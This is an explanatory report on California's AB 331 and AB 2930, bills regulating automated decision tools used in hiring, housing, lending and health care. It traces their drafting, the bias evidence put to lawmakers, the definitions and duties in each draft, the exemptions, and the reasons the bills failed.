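# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's automated decision tool bills in California: AB 331 (2023) and AB 2930 (2024)

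## Where the bills came from and how AB 331 failed in 2023

AB 331 and AB 2930 were two California bills against discrimination by AI tools that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic state Assembly member from Orinda, near Oakland, wrote both. Neither became law. The Assembly Appropriations Committee blocked AB 331 in May 2023. AB 2930 passed the Assembly a year later, was narrowed to employment decisions in August 2024, and failed when the session ended without a final vote on it.

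The bills call such a tool an automated decision tool, or ADT, and put duties on its developers and deployers. A developer designs or produces an ADT, or substantially modifies an AI system into one. A deployer uses an ADT to make decisions about people. For example, a firm that makes résumé-screening software is a developer, an employer that runs the software on its applicants is a deployer, and a bank that builds a loan-scoring tool for its own use is both.

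A California bill goes first to policy committees, which debate its merits, and then, if it would cost the state money, to an appropriations committee. That committee puts costly bills on its suspense file and later decides on all of them together. AB 331 ended on this file. In May 2023 more than 1,000 bills were waiting there, and lawmakers chose among them "swiftly and secretly", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Kills AI Bills but Social Media Restrictions Advance* (2023). A bill that survives can still stall on the floor, where its author can move it to the inactive file, the list of bills set aside without a vote. AB 2930 ended on that list. Bills still there when the two-year session ends are dead.

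When AB 331 had its first hearing, Jesse Gabriel chaired the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (the privacy committee), which handles most technology bills. In November 2023, Bauer-Kahan took over as chair, the Los Angeles Times' *California Assembly* (2023) reported. Wu (2024) noted in *AI To Be Top Focus for California Privacy Committee, Chair Says* that AI bills would now probably have to pass through her committee.

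### The Blueprint and the earlier California bills

AB 331 took its structure from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published on October 4, 2022. The Blueprint sets out five principles for automated systems and has no legal force. The bill's text of January 30, 2023, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 331*, only stated an intent to pass an "Artificial Intelligence Act" in line with four of the five principles. On March 16 Bauer-Kahan replaced that statement with duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2023), the staff analysis for the first hearing, matched each duty to its principle.

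| Blueprint principle | What AB 331 made of it |
|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Developers and deployers assess each ADT every year and send the result to the Civil Rights Department, the agency that enforces the state's civil rights laws |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Deployers may not use an ADT that discriminates; both parties run a program to manage the risk |
| Notice and explanation | Deployers tell people that an ADT is being used on them, and describe it in plain language |
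| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | Deployers offer another process on request, if the ADT alone decides and the alternative is technically feasible |
| Data privacy | Nothing, because California already had extensive privacy legislation |

The bill matched the Blueprint only loosely in places. The Blueprint also calls for consulting the public during a system's design and monitoring the system continuously afterwards, and the Judiciary Committee's analyst called the Blueprint "significantly more extensive" than the bill.

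AB 331 had forerunners, although Bauer-Kahan's office called it the first of its kind in the state. Ed Chau, then an Assemblymember from the Los Angeles area, had tried similar bills, AB 2269 in 2020 and AB 13 in 2021. AB 13 would have required contractors selling high-risk systems to state agencies to submit impact assessments, and the agencies to weigh what the contractors had done about bias. Opponents called the assessments too broad and said they would slow procurement, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 331*, a look back at both bills. Lawmakers eventually stripped out AB 13's text and reused the bill for an unrelated subject. AB 331 took up the impact assessment and extended it to private business.

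### The evidence lawmakers were given

The best evidence for the bill was a study of hospital software. Bauer-Kahan cited it in her office's March announcement of the bill's contents, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate Automated Decision Tools*. The California-Hawaii State Conference of the NAACP based its support letter on the same study.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, Science, 2019) studied an algorithm that gave patients risk scores to help hospitals pick people for a program of extra care. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th could qualify depending on what their doctor said. Black patients at the 97th percentile had on average 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, according to Chicago Booth's *How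 Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The researchers calculated that without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those picked automatically, instead of 17.7 percent.

Nobody had programmed the software to look at race this way. Its designers had it predict future health care costs as a stand-in for need, but American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients have worse access to treatment. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a routine accuracy check would have found nothing wrong. The original study covers a single algorithm at one academic medical center, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses, but the manufacturer addressed much of that concern by confirming the bias on national data from more than 3.5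 million patients. A version that predicted both health and cost reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite industry estimates that hospitals and insurers apply similar tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

The privacy committee's staff chose weaker examples in 2023. The largest was a fraud-detection system that the State of Michigan ran with little human oversight between 2013 and 2015. Citing Time magazine, the committee reported that the system had wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and that fewer than 8 percent of the charges held up on appeal. Some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. The harm was severe, but AB 331 prohibited only discrimination, and nothing in the committee's account indicates that the false accusations fell more heavily on one race, sex or age group. Under the bill,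 Michigan's agency would have had to assess its system and notify the people it judged, but errors that affected all groups equally would not have violated the central ban.

The same goes for the committee's other two cases. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona because its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. That was an engineering failure and hardly a decision about access. A Black man in Maryland spent nine days in jail after facial recognition software misidentified him. The software may fail more often on Black faces, but one arrest cannot establish that.

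By the time AB 2930 came up, the staff had collected more relevant cases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024) described a hiring system that Amazon had trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. In 2015 Amazon found that the system was rating women lower. By the committee's account, the company decided against automating its hiring, so the case is good evidence of how a model absorbs old patterns but doesn't show that any woman lost a job because of it. The analysis also cited a finding by The Markup, a news site, that in 2019 mortgage lenders were 80 percent more likely to turn down Black applicants than similar white ones. As reported there, the figure describes lenders' decisions and does not separate the software's effect from the loan officers'.

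COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for use in bail and sentencing, is the hardest case to classify. In 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low-risk. The committee's summary left out the reply from the developer, Northpointe, that among defendants with equal scores, similar shares of both groups went on to reoffend.

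Both claims can be true at once. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60 percent of those flagged in each group reoffend. The tool treats the groups equally in Northpointe's sense. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 40 percent, and 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 percent. When the underlying rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalize both measures. Whether COMPAS discriminates therefore depends on which measure the law adopts, and AB 331 did not specify one.

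Of the cases put before lawmakers, only the hospital algorithm clearly shows a tool in use disfavoring people of one race through a known mechanism. An impact assessment could plausibly have caught the problem.

### From introduction to the suspense file

Bauer-Kahan expanded the bill before its first hearing. The March 30 version also covered state and local agencies, added characteristics such as age and disability to the required bias analysis, which had been limited to sex, race and ethnicity, and made each day of using an ADT without a filed assessment a separate violation, with a fine of up to $10,000.

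The business groups were responding to that version. CalChamber's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce dated April 4, had eighteen signatories, including associations of banks, grocers and manufacturers and the technology associations TechNet and NetChoice. The California Apartment Association wrote separately, bringing the total to the nineteen trade associations that the committee counted as opponents. The letter's first objection was to the private right of action, which would let individuals sue. It also objected that two state agencies were already writing rules on the same subject and that the bill covered too much. Its best example was an emergency room, where staff could hardly stop to notify patients that a triage tool was ranking them. The committee's analyst took this concern seriously and suggested an amendment.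 Another example, a small business whose appointment calendar might count as an ADT, is less convincing because the bill covered only tools made or adapted for consequential decisions.

Landlords rely on credit and eviction reports. The California Apartment Association (2023) objected that an owner whose applicant opted out of those reports "would have no objective way to make a decision".

The bill had few supporters, and none were companies. The NAACP's state conference, Oakland Privacy, the Israeli-American Civic Action Network and the Santa Monica Democratic Club backed it, and the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, joined them a week later. The one labor union on the committees' lists, the California Nurses Association, registered only "concern".

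The privacy committee nevertheless passed the bill 8 to 3 on April 11, and the Judiciary Committee passed it by the same margin on April 18. The judiciary analyst thought it "arguably unduly expansive" to let anyone sue over any breach, such as a missing assessment. To secure the second vote, Bauer-Kahan agreed to limit private suits to people whom discrimination had actually harmed and to leave enforcement of the remaining duties to public prosecutors. The last text of the bill, the California Legislature's *AB-331 Automated decision tools* (2023), contains the change.

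The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee. The Civil Rights Department estimated that it would need 45 to 60 permanent employees to receive assessments and collect fines, at a cost of $17 million to $20 million a year. On May 17 the committee placed AB 331 on the suspense file, and on May 18 it held the bill there.

### Why the committee held it

The official history gives no reason for AB 331's failure. The cost estimate, a state deficit of $32 billion, and a long list of opponents are documented, but how much each influenced the committee has to be inferred. Most of the people who offered an explanation had an interest in it.

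Bauer-Kahan blamed AB 331's failure on the state's finances, telling Wu in *California's Work on AI Laws Stalls Amid Fiscal, Tech Concerns* that the bill had strong Democratic support and would have passed in a better fiscal year. The fate of two other bills fits her account. SB 313, which would have set up a state Office of Artificial Intelligence and regulated only state agencies, failed in the same round, and its author also cited cost. AB 302, which called only for an inventory of the state's own high-risk systems, survived.

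The cost estimate was uncertain, though. The department warned that it had no reliable count of how many companies would file, and the appropriations analyst called the estimate "somewhat speculative" and expected fines to bring in an unknown but probably significant sum. The committee could also have narrowed the bill instead of killing it, as the Senate Appropriations Committee did that same week with a contested social media bill, according to Bloomberg Law. Nobody narrowed AB 331, probably in part because of the opposition to it.

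Lobbyists instead blamed the drafting. Carl Szabo of NetChoice told Wu that the definition of AI was broad enough to cover an Excel spreadsheet. That is a fair reading of the definition, but the bill would not have covered an ordinary spreadsheet, which is neither marketed nor modified to make consequential decisions. Peter Leroe-Muñoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group said that some lawmakers, whom he did not name, shared the industry's doubts about whether companies could comply.

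The right to sue is a more likely explanation for the bill's failure. Bauer-Kahan acknowledged that it had caused concern, and the April amendment had not won over the opponents. Jaime Huff of the Civil Justice Association of California, which had signed the Chamber's letter, told Capitol Weekly that enforcement by the attorney general would be acceptable because "it's not for profit". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that without strong enforcement a bill is "just a lot of pretty words". The appropriations analysis attached no cost to private suits, so if they caused the bill to fail, the reason was political rather than budgetary.

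Most likely, both factors contributed. The deficit gave the committee a defensible reason to stop a costly bill, and with nineteen trade associations opposed, it had little reason to save it. Bauer-Kahan's next draft addressed both problems, so it does not show which one stopped AB 331. By April 2024, AB 2930 required companies to hand over assessments only when the Civil Rights Department asked for them, and it allowed only public attorneys to sue.

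AB 331 remained formally pending for eight more months. Under the state constitution, a bill introduced in the first year of a session must pass its own house by January 31 of the second. AB 331 died on that date in 2024, according to *AB 331* on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 on February 15.

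## Which tools, decisions and outcomes the bills covered

The scope of AB 331 and AB 2930 depended on three definitions. The bills placed duties on a company only if it made or used an automated decision tool (ADT). An AI system counted as an ADT only if it played a part in a consequential decision, and the main ban covered only algorithmic discrimination. Bauer-Kahan rewrote parts of all three definitions. LegiScan's *CA AB2930* (2024) lists eight amended drafts of the second bill, and the most important wording changes date from April and June 2024.

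| Draft | Purpose of the tool | Weight of its output | Kind of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 331 (spring 2023) and AB 2930 as introduced (February 15, 2024) | "specifically developed and marketed" or "specifically modified" for consequential decisions | Makes the decision or is a "controlling factor" (undefined) | "unjustified" |
| AB 2930, late April 2024 | "specifically developed" or "specifically modified" for them | Makes the decision or is a "substantial factor" (undefined) | "unjustified" |
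| AB 2930, June 24, 2024 | Any purpose | Makes the decision or is a "substantial factor" (defined) | "unlawful" |

The last draft of AB 2930, from August 2024, kept the terms "substantial factor" and "unlawful" but cut the list of fields to employment and renamed the automated decision tool an "automated decision system" (AGORA, *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)*, 2024).

### The tool: from "controlling" to "substantial" factor

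The February 15 version of *AB 2930* (2024) kept AB 331's definition of an automated decision tool unchanged. The tool had to use AI and either make consequential decisions or be a "controlling factor" in them. It also had to be built and marketed, or modified, specifically for that purpose. An employer who asked a general-purpose chatbot to choose among applicants would probably have had no duties under the bill, because the chatbot wasn't built or marketed for hiring.

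Neither bill defined "controlling factor". In April 2023, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the omission, saying it allowed flexibility. The committee suggested the term meant that the tool's output must "ultimately determine the decision", so that a significantly different output would have led to a different decision.

The phrase also appeared in a model bill from Workday, whose personnel software more than half of the Fortune 500 use. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported in March 2024 that the draft, marked confidential, had circulated among state lawmakers. Its line about tools developed, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor" appeared, with slight differences, in at least six states' bills. Bauer-Kahan's press release on the California bill quoted Chandler Morse, a Workday vice president,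 as "pleased to have contributed to its development". The match alone cannot show who wrote the line first, because AB 331 already contained it in the spring of 2023 and The Record gives no date for Workday's draft.

Critics thought this limit would let almost any company avoid the law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an April 3 letter from fifteen consumer, labor and civil rights groups, described two ways to exploit it. A developer could state in its marketing that the tool was not designed to be a controlling factor in any decision. A deployer could have an employee rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations and say that the employee had decided. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Record that such an employer would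 not even have to tell workers about the tool. Few workers would then be able to dispute the employer's claim.

The letter cited as evidence New York City's hiring law, which also covers only tools that dominate the decision. Researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society had found few companies carrying out the audits or making the disclosures that the law requires. This finding fits the critics' prediction, but employers could also have failed to comply because they expected no penalty. One of the letter's signatories had helped produce the finding.

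Workday replied that decisions controlled by AI differ from those in which "an informed human is in the loop" and answers for the result. The distinction is real, since a recruiter who reads the files and often departs from the ranking can catch mistakes that one who approves every ranking without review would miss. But the definition didn't depend on whether the human was informed.

On the committee's reading, a deployer whose staff approved a tool's output without review would still have been covered once the facts came out, because the output would still have determined the decision. The disclaimer was a more serious gap, because the definition depended on what developers had built and marketed a tool to do, and a developer could sell the same ranking software as merely advisory.

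The fifteen groups asked for "contributing factor" instead, arguing that existing civil rights law already applies wherever an impermissible factor influenced a decision, even if that factor was not decisive. Bauer-Kahan chose "substantial factor". According to the privacy committee's analysis of April 16, 2024, she accepted that "controlling" might set the bar too high but did not want to cover algorithms too minor to alter the outcome. By April 23 the words "and marketed" had also been removed, which made a marketing disclaimer less useful. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis of that date, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024), listed only the advocacy group Secure Justice in support, though Workday had also been listed a week earlier.

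On June 24 Bauer-Kahan dropped the purpose test. The amended text defined an ADT as any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and a substantial factor as an element "capable of altering the outcome" of the process. The chatbot that picks applicants would have counted as an ADT under this definition. Consumer Reports moved to full support of the bill and said the new definition had closed a loophole.

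The new definition set a low bar. Suppose an employer scores applicants out of 100, with up to 70 points from an interview and up to 30 from an ADT, and hires everyone who reaches 60. It's doubtful that the tool is "controlling", because it cannot get anyone hired alone and cannot keep out an applicant with 60 or more interview points. But it can decide the outcome for anyone with 30 to 59 interview points, so it is "capable of altering the outcome". Even if the tool counted for only 5 points and the interview for 95, the tool could still decide the outcome for applicants with 55 to 59 interview points. Read literally, the definition covers nearly any input that counts at all, which is close to the "contributing factor" that the fifteen groups had wanted.

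When the bill lost its purpose test in June, it also lost the best answer to the lobbyists' complaint about Excel spreadsheets. The remaining answer depended on the definition of AI, which Bauer-Kahan had replaced in April. The new definition required a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A spreadsheet that applies a formula typed in by its user arguably doesn't meet that requirement.

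### The decision: thirteen fields and one standard

A consequential decision was one with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect on an individual's life" in a field the bill listed. The final text of AB 331 listed eleven fields, ending with a catch-all for "access to benefits or services or assignment of penalties" that might have covered almost any business. AB 2930 limited that clause to benefits, services and penalties from the government.

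Thirteen other fields stood beside it in the California Legislature's text of July 3, 2024:

- employment: pay, promotion, hiring, termination and some automated task allocation
- education, from admissions and financial aid to discipline and the detection of cheating
- housing and lodging, including short-term rentals
- utilities, among them internet access and transportation
- family planning
- adoption, reproductive services and child protection assessments
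- health care and health insurance
- financial services
- pretrial risk assessments, sentencing and parole
- legal services
- private arbitration
- mediation
- voting

Even groups that wanted a strong bill disliked parts of the list. In the April letter, they asked Bauer-Kahan to explicitly cover targeted job advertising and LinkedIn candidate searches, and to remove everything that happens after hiring. They argued that automated management does harm beyond discrimination and that lawmakers should work with unions to write separate rules for it.

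The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the breadth, telling the privacy committee that the bill offered "a one-size-fits all solution" to a problem too complex for a single set of standards. It accepted that some general principles might hold everywhere, but said that applying them "depends heavily on context". For example, a false alarm from a bail score can keep someone in jail, while one from a cheating detector may lower a student's grade. A sensible regulator might tolerate different error rates for the two tools and require different appeals.

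The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected that the bill required an assessment of "any" automated decision tool, whether or not its use posed a significant risk. Health care, finance and insurance groups each sought an exemption for their own industry, arguing that other laws already regulated it.

The definition partly answers the Consumer Technology Association, because requiring a significant effect already excluded tools when little was at stake. The privacy committee explained in 2023 that the bill didn't cover automated elevators and telephone switchboards, which replaced human operators but make no consequential decisions. But a tool can serve an important decision and still carry little risk of bias, as is probably true of a program that checks whether an applicant for a nursing job holds a current license. However, as with the hospital algorithm, a company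 often cannot know whether a tool is harmless until someone has examined it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection is harder to dismiss. The bill prescribed the topics of an assessment but left the method to the company, so a hospital and a landlord could have covered the same topics in quite different ways, and neither would have known from the bill when it had done enough. The requirement of a significant effect was also vague in borderline cases. The covered fields included transportation and lodging, so if an algorithm raised the price of a taxi ride or a hotel room, a court would have had to decide whether the effect was "material".

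### The outcome: from "unjustified" to "unlawful" discrimination

Until June 2024, algorithmic discrimination under the bills meant that an automated decision tool "contributes to unjustified differential treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of a protected characteristic. Neither bill defined "unjustified". The protected characteristics included race, sex, age, disability, limited English proficiency and reproductive health. A résumé screener that subtracts points for attending a women's college would be an example of differential treatment. A differential impact arises when a rule applied to everyone leaves one group worse off, as the hospital algorithm's rule did.

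The June 24 draft replaced that word with "unlawful discrimination", which it defined as a violation of any state or federal law against discrimination, including California's Fair Employment and Housing Act and the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which guarantees equal service in businesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2 analysis attributes the change to complaints from businesses that the old wording was unclear.

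Google made the case at greatest length, in a letter that the Senate committee quoted. It said that "unjustified" had "no clear contours" and no tie to California's civil rights laws, and argued that software would therefore have to meet a different standard from human decision makers. A landlord might lawfully turn down an applicant by hand but break the law by reaching the same result with an automated decision tool. Google held that whatever is illegal without AI is also illegal with it. It asked for "unjustified" to be replaced with "unlawful", and "contributes to" with "results in".

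Google also argued that, even with the word "unlawful" in the text, a separate ban would cause confusion by adding a new way to enforce existing prohibitions. It preferred that lawmakers clarify the existing civil rights statutes where necessary and use the new law only to punish failures of assessment, governance and transparency.

The complaint about clarity was fair, but the principle that everything illegal without AI is also illegal with it does not support the objection to two standards. For that, Google needed to show that everything legal without AI must also be legal with it. Lawmakers could have had a reason for a stricter rule on software, because a biased tool repeats its error for every deployer that buys it, while a biased manager affects one office. Google's last step has some force, since one act could have led to proceedings under two laws. But from April 2024 the separate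 ban also applied to developers, who sell a tool without making the decision and whom older civil rights laws reach less directly.

When Bauer-Kahan accepted "unlawful" in place of "unjustified", she gave up the chance to forbid disparities that other laws allow. The hospital software's use of cost as a stand-in for need was easy to call unjustified, but to call it unlawful, a public attorney would have had to name a statute it violated. The change also meant, at least on paper, that a tool like COMPAS would be judged by whichever measure of fairness existing law uses, if it uses one.

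AB 2930's definition of algorithmic discrimination kept "contributes to" rather than the "results in" Google wanted, so it could still cover a tool that was one of several causes of unlawful discrimination. Bauer-Kahan had made a similarly partial change to AB 331 on April 19, 2023. She narrowed the ban from uses that "contribute" to algorithmic discrimination to uses that "result" in it, but left "contributes to" in the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which undid much of the effect.

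The bill also kept its separate enforcement, with its own civil penalty, and the duty to look for discrimination before anyone complained. Its remedies would have added to existing ones, and complying with it would not have been a defense under other laws. Google was still among the bill's opponents on July 2.

### Four test cases

The privacy committee's example of a controlling factor was a credit score that could outweigh everything else in a home loan decision. The example may not meet the committee's own stricter wording, because a score that *could* outweigh the rest does not determine every loan, and its developer could have marketed it as one input among many. Neither point would have mattered under the June draft, because the score can change the outcome of an application and a home loan is a financial service with an obvious effect on a person's life. Whether the score discriminates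 is a separate question. If it led a bank to refuse more applicants of one race, the bank could have argued under the earlier drafts that the score was justified because it predicts default. Under the June draft, the case would have depended on fair-lending law.

Software that schedules fast-food workers' shifts makes its decisions itself, so its influence is not in doubt, and whether a bill covered it depended on which decisions the bill listed. AB 331 included "automated task allocation" without limits, and the committee concluded that a scheduler would likely qualify. AB 2930, from its first draft, covered such software only if it "limits, segregates, or classifies employees" to set material terms of employment. A program that assigns shifts based on workers' stated availability would probably not have been covered. One that rates workers and gives low scorers fewer hours would have been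 covered, because hours affect pay. If its ratings penalized workers who refused shifts on a holy day, it might also have discriminated by religion.

The third case, from Bauer-Kahan, was a tool that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend, reused to decide who gets reentry services, the help that people receive after prison. She gave it as an example of a tool "specifically modified" for a consequential decision. But if a county applied the old score unchanged, the tool would not have been modified, so it would have had to count as an ADT because of its original purpose, such as informing parole decisions. The June draft removed that difficulty. Reentry services were also covered less fully by AB 2930 than by AB 331. AB 331's catch-all covered any services, but AB 2930's criminal justice entry named only pretrial assessments, sentencing and parole, so reentry help counted mainly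 as a government service, and a charity's privately funded program might not have been covered.

Reusing the tool also changes whom its mistakes hurt. A falsely high score hurts a defendant at a bail hearing, but it helps a former prisoner if the county gives services to those at highest risk. An assessment of the tool for bail would therefore be little help in judging whether it discriminates when used to allocate services.

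The last example is a résumé ranking that a recruiter always follows. Every draft covered hiring. The ranking was in substance a "controlling factor" because it determined who got an interview, but a vendor that had built and sold it as advice could have disputed that label, and applicants might never have learned that the tool existed. Under the June definition, the recruiter's habits would not have affected coverage, because the ranking can alter the outcome even if the recruiter overrules it half the time. The recruiter's routine approval could still have helped the employer, because applicants could ask for an alternative to the tool only if the decision rested "solely" on its output.

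## What developers and deployers would have had to do

The July 3, 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024), which predates the August cuts, contains the bill's most extensive duties. Companies would have had to assess their automated decision tools, tell people about them, and stop using any in which they found a risk of discrimination. AB 331 had more limited versions of most of these duties.

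### Assessments, documents and governance

A developer would have had to carry out an impact assessment before offering a tool to anyone, and a deployer before first using it. Both would have had to repeat the assessment every year. For tools already on the market or in use before 2025, the first assessment would have been due before January 1, 2026. An update that materially changed a tool's uses or outcomes would have required another assessment "as soon as feasible".

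The deployer would have had to write down the tool's purpose, the personal information it processed, the traits it measured in people, and why they were relevant to the decision. It would also have had to analyze the risk of algorithmic discrimination, describe its safeguards, consider whether a less discriminatory method would work, and explain how it tested the tool's validity and reliability. For example, an employer whose résumé screener penalized gaps in employment would have had to explain why gaps matter for the job and check whether the rule disfavors women. The developer's assessment would have included much of the same information, but the developer would not have had to justify the traits measured or look for less discriminatory methods.

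The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 331* (2023) required less. A deployer had to describe safeguards only against risks it already knew about, and it didn't have to assess a tool before using it. The first draft of AB 2930 didn't require an assessment before use either. The fifteen groups behind the Consumer Reports letter pointed out that an employer could start using a tool on January 3, 2025, and finish the assessment on January 2, 2026. By late June, Bauer-Kahan had changed the bill to require the assessment before use.

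Business groups objected to requiring assessments from both developers and deployers. Twenty-one associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued in CCIA's *CA AB 2930 Coalition Opposition Letter* (April 9, 2024) that a deployer may not understand how a tool works and a developer cannot control what its customers do with it. The July text partly addressed these objections by requiring a developer to give each deployer the results of its assessment, along with documents on the tool's intended uses, known limitations, testing and type of training data. AB 331 would have required developers to share similar documents but not their assessment results.

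Developers could have withheld trade secrets from deployers. The fifteen groups wanted to remove this protection because a developer might call so much of its tool proprietary that the deployer could not complete its own assessment. Bauer-Kahan instead agreed to a safeguard that the Senate Judiciary Committee's analyst had found in Colorado's new AI law. A developer that withheld information would have had to tell the deployer so and give its reason, but it still would not have had to provide the information.

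Developers and deployers would also have had to run a governance program, with standing procedures for finding and managing risks of discrimination, scaled to the company's size and resources. At least one employee would have overseen the program, with the authority to tell the employer that a tool broke the law. The employer would then have had to investigate promptly. Companies would have had to keep their assessments for five years, up from two in AB 331, and publish a summary of the kinds of automated decision tools they used or sold.

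### Notice, explanation and the opt-out

AB 2930 would have required a deployer to notify people before an ADT made a decision about them or was a substantial factor in one. The notice would have had to describe which traits the tool measured, how they counted in the decision and what the tool's output looked like. It would also have had to summarize the latest impact assessment and appear in English and in every other language spoken by at least 1 percent of Californians. AB 331 would have required the notice to include only the tool's purpose, contact details and a plain-language description of the tool.

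The business associations raised the emergency room problem again in 2024, and the July text still had no exception for emergencies. It did allow a more general notice when a deployer could not reach people directly, so a hospital might have been able to rely on a sign at the entrance.

AB 2930 would have required the deployer, after a decision, to explain the main factors behind it and the tool's role, and to give the person a chance to correct wrong data. AB 331 had no such requirement. A rejected tenant could have learned that an eviction record led to the rejection and shown that the record belonged to someone else. But AB 2930 did not require the landlord to reconsider, and by then the apartment might have gone to another applicant.

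The right to opt out was much narrower than the right to notice, so many people would have been notified about a tool they had no right to refuse. The opt-out applied only if the decision rested "solely" on the tool's output and an alternative was "technically feasible". The Assembly privacy committee's staff took "solely" to mean that no human had any discretion. When Bauer-Kahan widened the bill to cover tools that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, she left the opt-out as it was.

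The fifteen groups warned that rubber-stamping would also defeat the opt-out. Staff at the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) also thought the opt-out right was too narrow. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) recommended extending it to decisions in which an automated decision tool played a substantial role.

The business associations also objected to the condition that an alternative be technically feasible. "Anything is technically feasible, with sufficient time and money," they wrote, but a separate process is often impractical. They had a point, because the phrase refers to whether an alternative is possible, not to what it costs. A bank could hire people to read the files of everyone who opts out of its loan-scoring tool, however expensive that became. Neither bill defined the phrase, so a court would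 have had to decide whether cost counted. The alternative also did not have to involve a human. The bill required only "an alternative selection process or accommodation", so different software might have qualified.

### The exemptions

Deployers with fewer than 55 employees would not have had to assess their tools or run a governance program, unless they had used an automated decision tool that affected more than 999 people in the previous calendar year. AB 331 and the first draft of AB 2930 set the limit at 25 employees. Small deployers would still have had to give people notice, an explanation and any required opt-out. Small developers got no exemption.

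AB 2930 added a second exemption for deployers that used a vendor's tool as intended. They could skip the assessment before first use if they had not substantially modified the tool and the vendor had assessed it and supplied the required documents. It is unclear whether they still had to do the annual assessments. The bill waived only an assessment "before using" the tool, but the Senate committee's analyst and the CPPA's staff both described the exemption as if it covered all assessments.

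The table shows what a 40-person firm would have had to do under the July text if it screened 1,200 job applicants a year with an unmodified vendor tool and the vendor had met its own obligations. It also shows what would have changed if the firm screened only 500 applicants a year.

| Duty | 1,200 applicants a year | 500 applicants a year |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before first use | No | No |
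| Annual impact assessment | Unclear | No |
| Governance program | Yes | No |
| Notice, explanation and correction | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-out | If the tool alone decides and an alternative is feasible | If the tool alone decides and an alternative is feasible |
| Published summary of its tools | Yes | Yes |

Because AB 2930 counted people affected in the previous calendar year, even the firm with 1,200 applicants would have had no governance duty in its first year of using automated decision tools. Under AB 331, the firm would have been too large for the small-business exemption, so it would have had to do a full assessment every year and maintain a governance program whether it screened 1,200 people or 500.

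If the firm had 500 applicants, only the vendor would have assessed the tool. The vendor might have caught a flaw in the software, but it could not have seen how the firm's cutoff score affected its applicants.

AB 2930 also exempted cybersecurity technology, which AB 331 had not. The June amendments extended this exemption to technology designed to detect fraud, deception or "any illegal activity". The Senate committee's analyst warned of a loophole and noted that Colorado's similar exemption does not apply when the tool makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. The July 3 text contained no such limit, so, read literally, it would have exempted software like Michigan's unemployment-fraud system.

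The June amendments also made every assessment that a company gave the state exempt from public-records requests. The February draft had protected only the trade secrets in the assessments. The associations argued that companies would assess their tools more candidly if the results could not become "fodder for litigation". In 2023, the privacy committee's staff had cautioned that secrecy could make it harder for the public and the government to respond to problems with ADTs.

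### From a flat ban to a ban based on self-assessment

AB 331 and the first drafts of AB 2930 would have prohibited deployers from using a tool that resulted in algorithmic discrimination, whether or not they knew about it. In April 2024 Bauer-Kahan added a matching ban for developers. By late June she had replaced both bans. A deployer whose own impact assessment identified a "reasonable risk" of algorithmic discrimination would instead have had to stop using the tool until it had mitigated the risk. A developer that found such a risk would have been unable to offer the tool to deployers until it had done the same.

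The new ban could have prevented harm earlier than the flat ban, which applied only once a tool had discriminated. But it depended on how honestly and competently companies examined their own products. The developer of the hospital algorithm could have run only a routine accuracy check, found no risk and kept selling the algorithm. Under the flat ban, a prosecutor could have used the outside researchers' findings against the developer. The new ban also would not have covered deployers exempt from assessment, because they would have had no finding to trigger it. Other civil rights laws would still have applied to them.

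In April, the fifteen groups had asked for independent auditors with full access to the tool and no financial or personal ties to the company. They argued that such auditors were more likely to report truthfully. Bauer-Kahan's amendments that month responded to three of the groups' five main requests, but not to this one.

The case for self-assessment was reasonable. The privacy committee's staff thought that developers and deployers "possess the most knowledge about the systems they work with", and a developer can fix a problem during design, before an auditor would normally see the tool. Outside audits would probably also have cost small deployers more. An audit requirement does not guarantee audits either, as poor compliance with New York City's hiring law suggests. And an auditor whom the company pays has some reason to please it, even without other ties.

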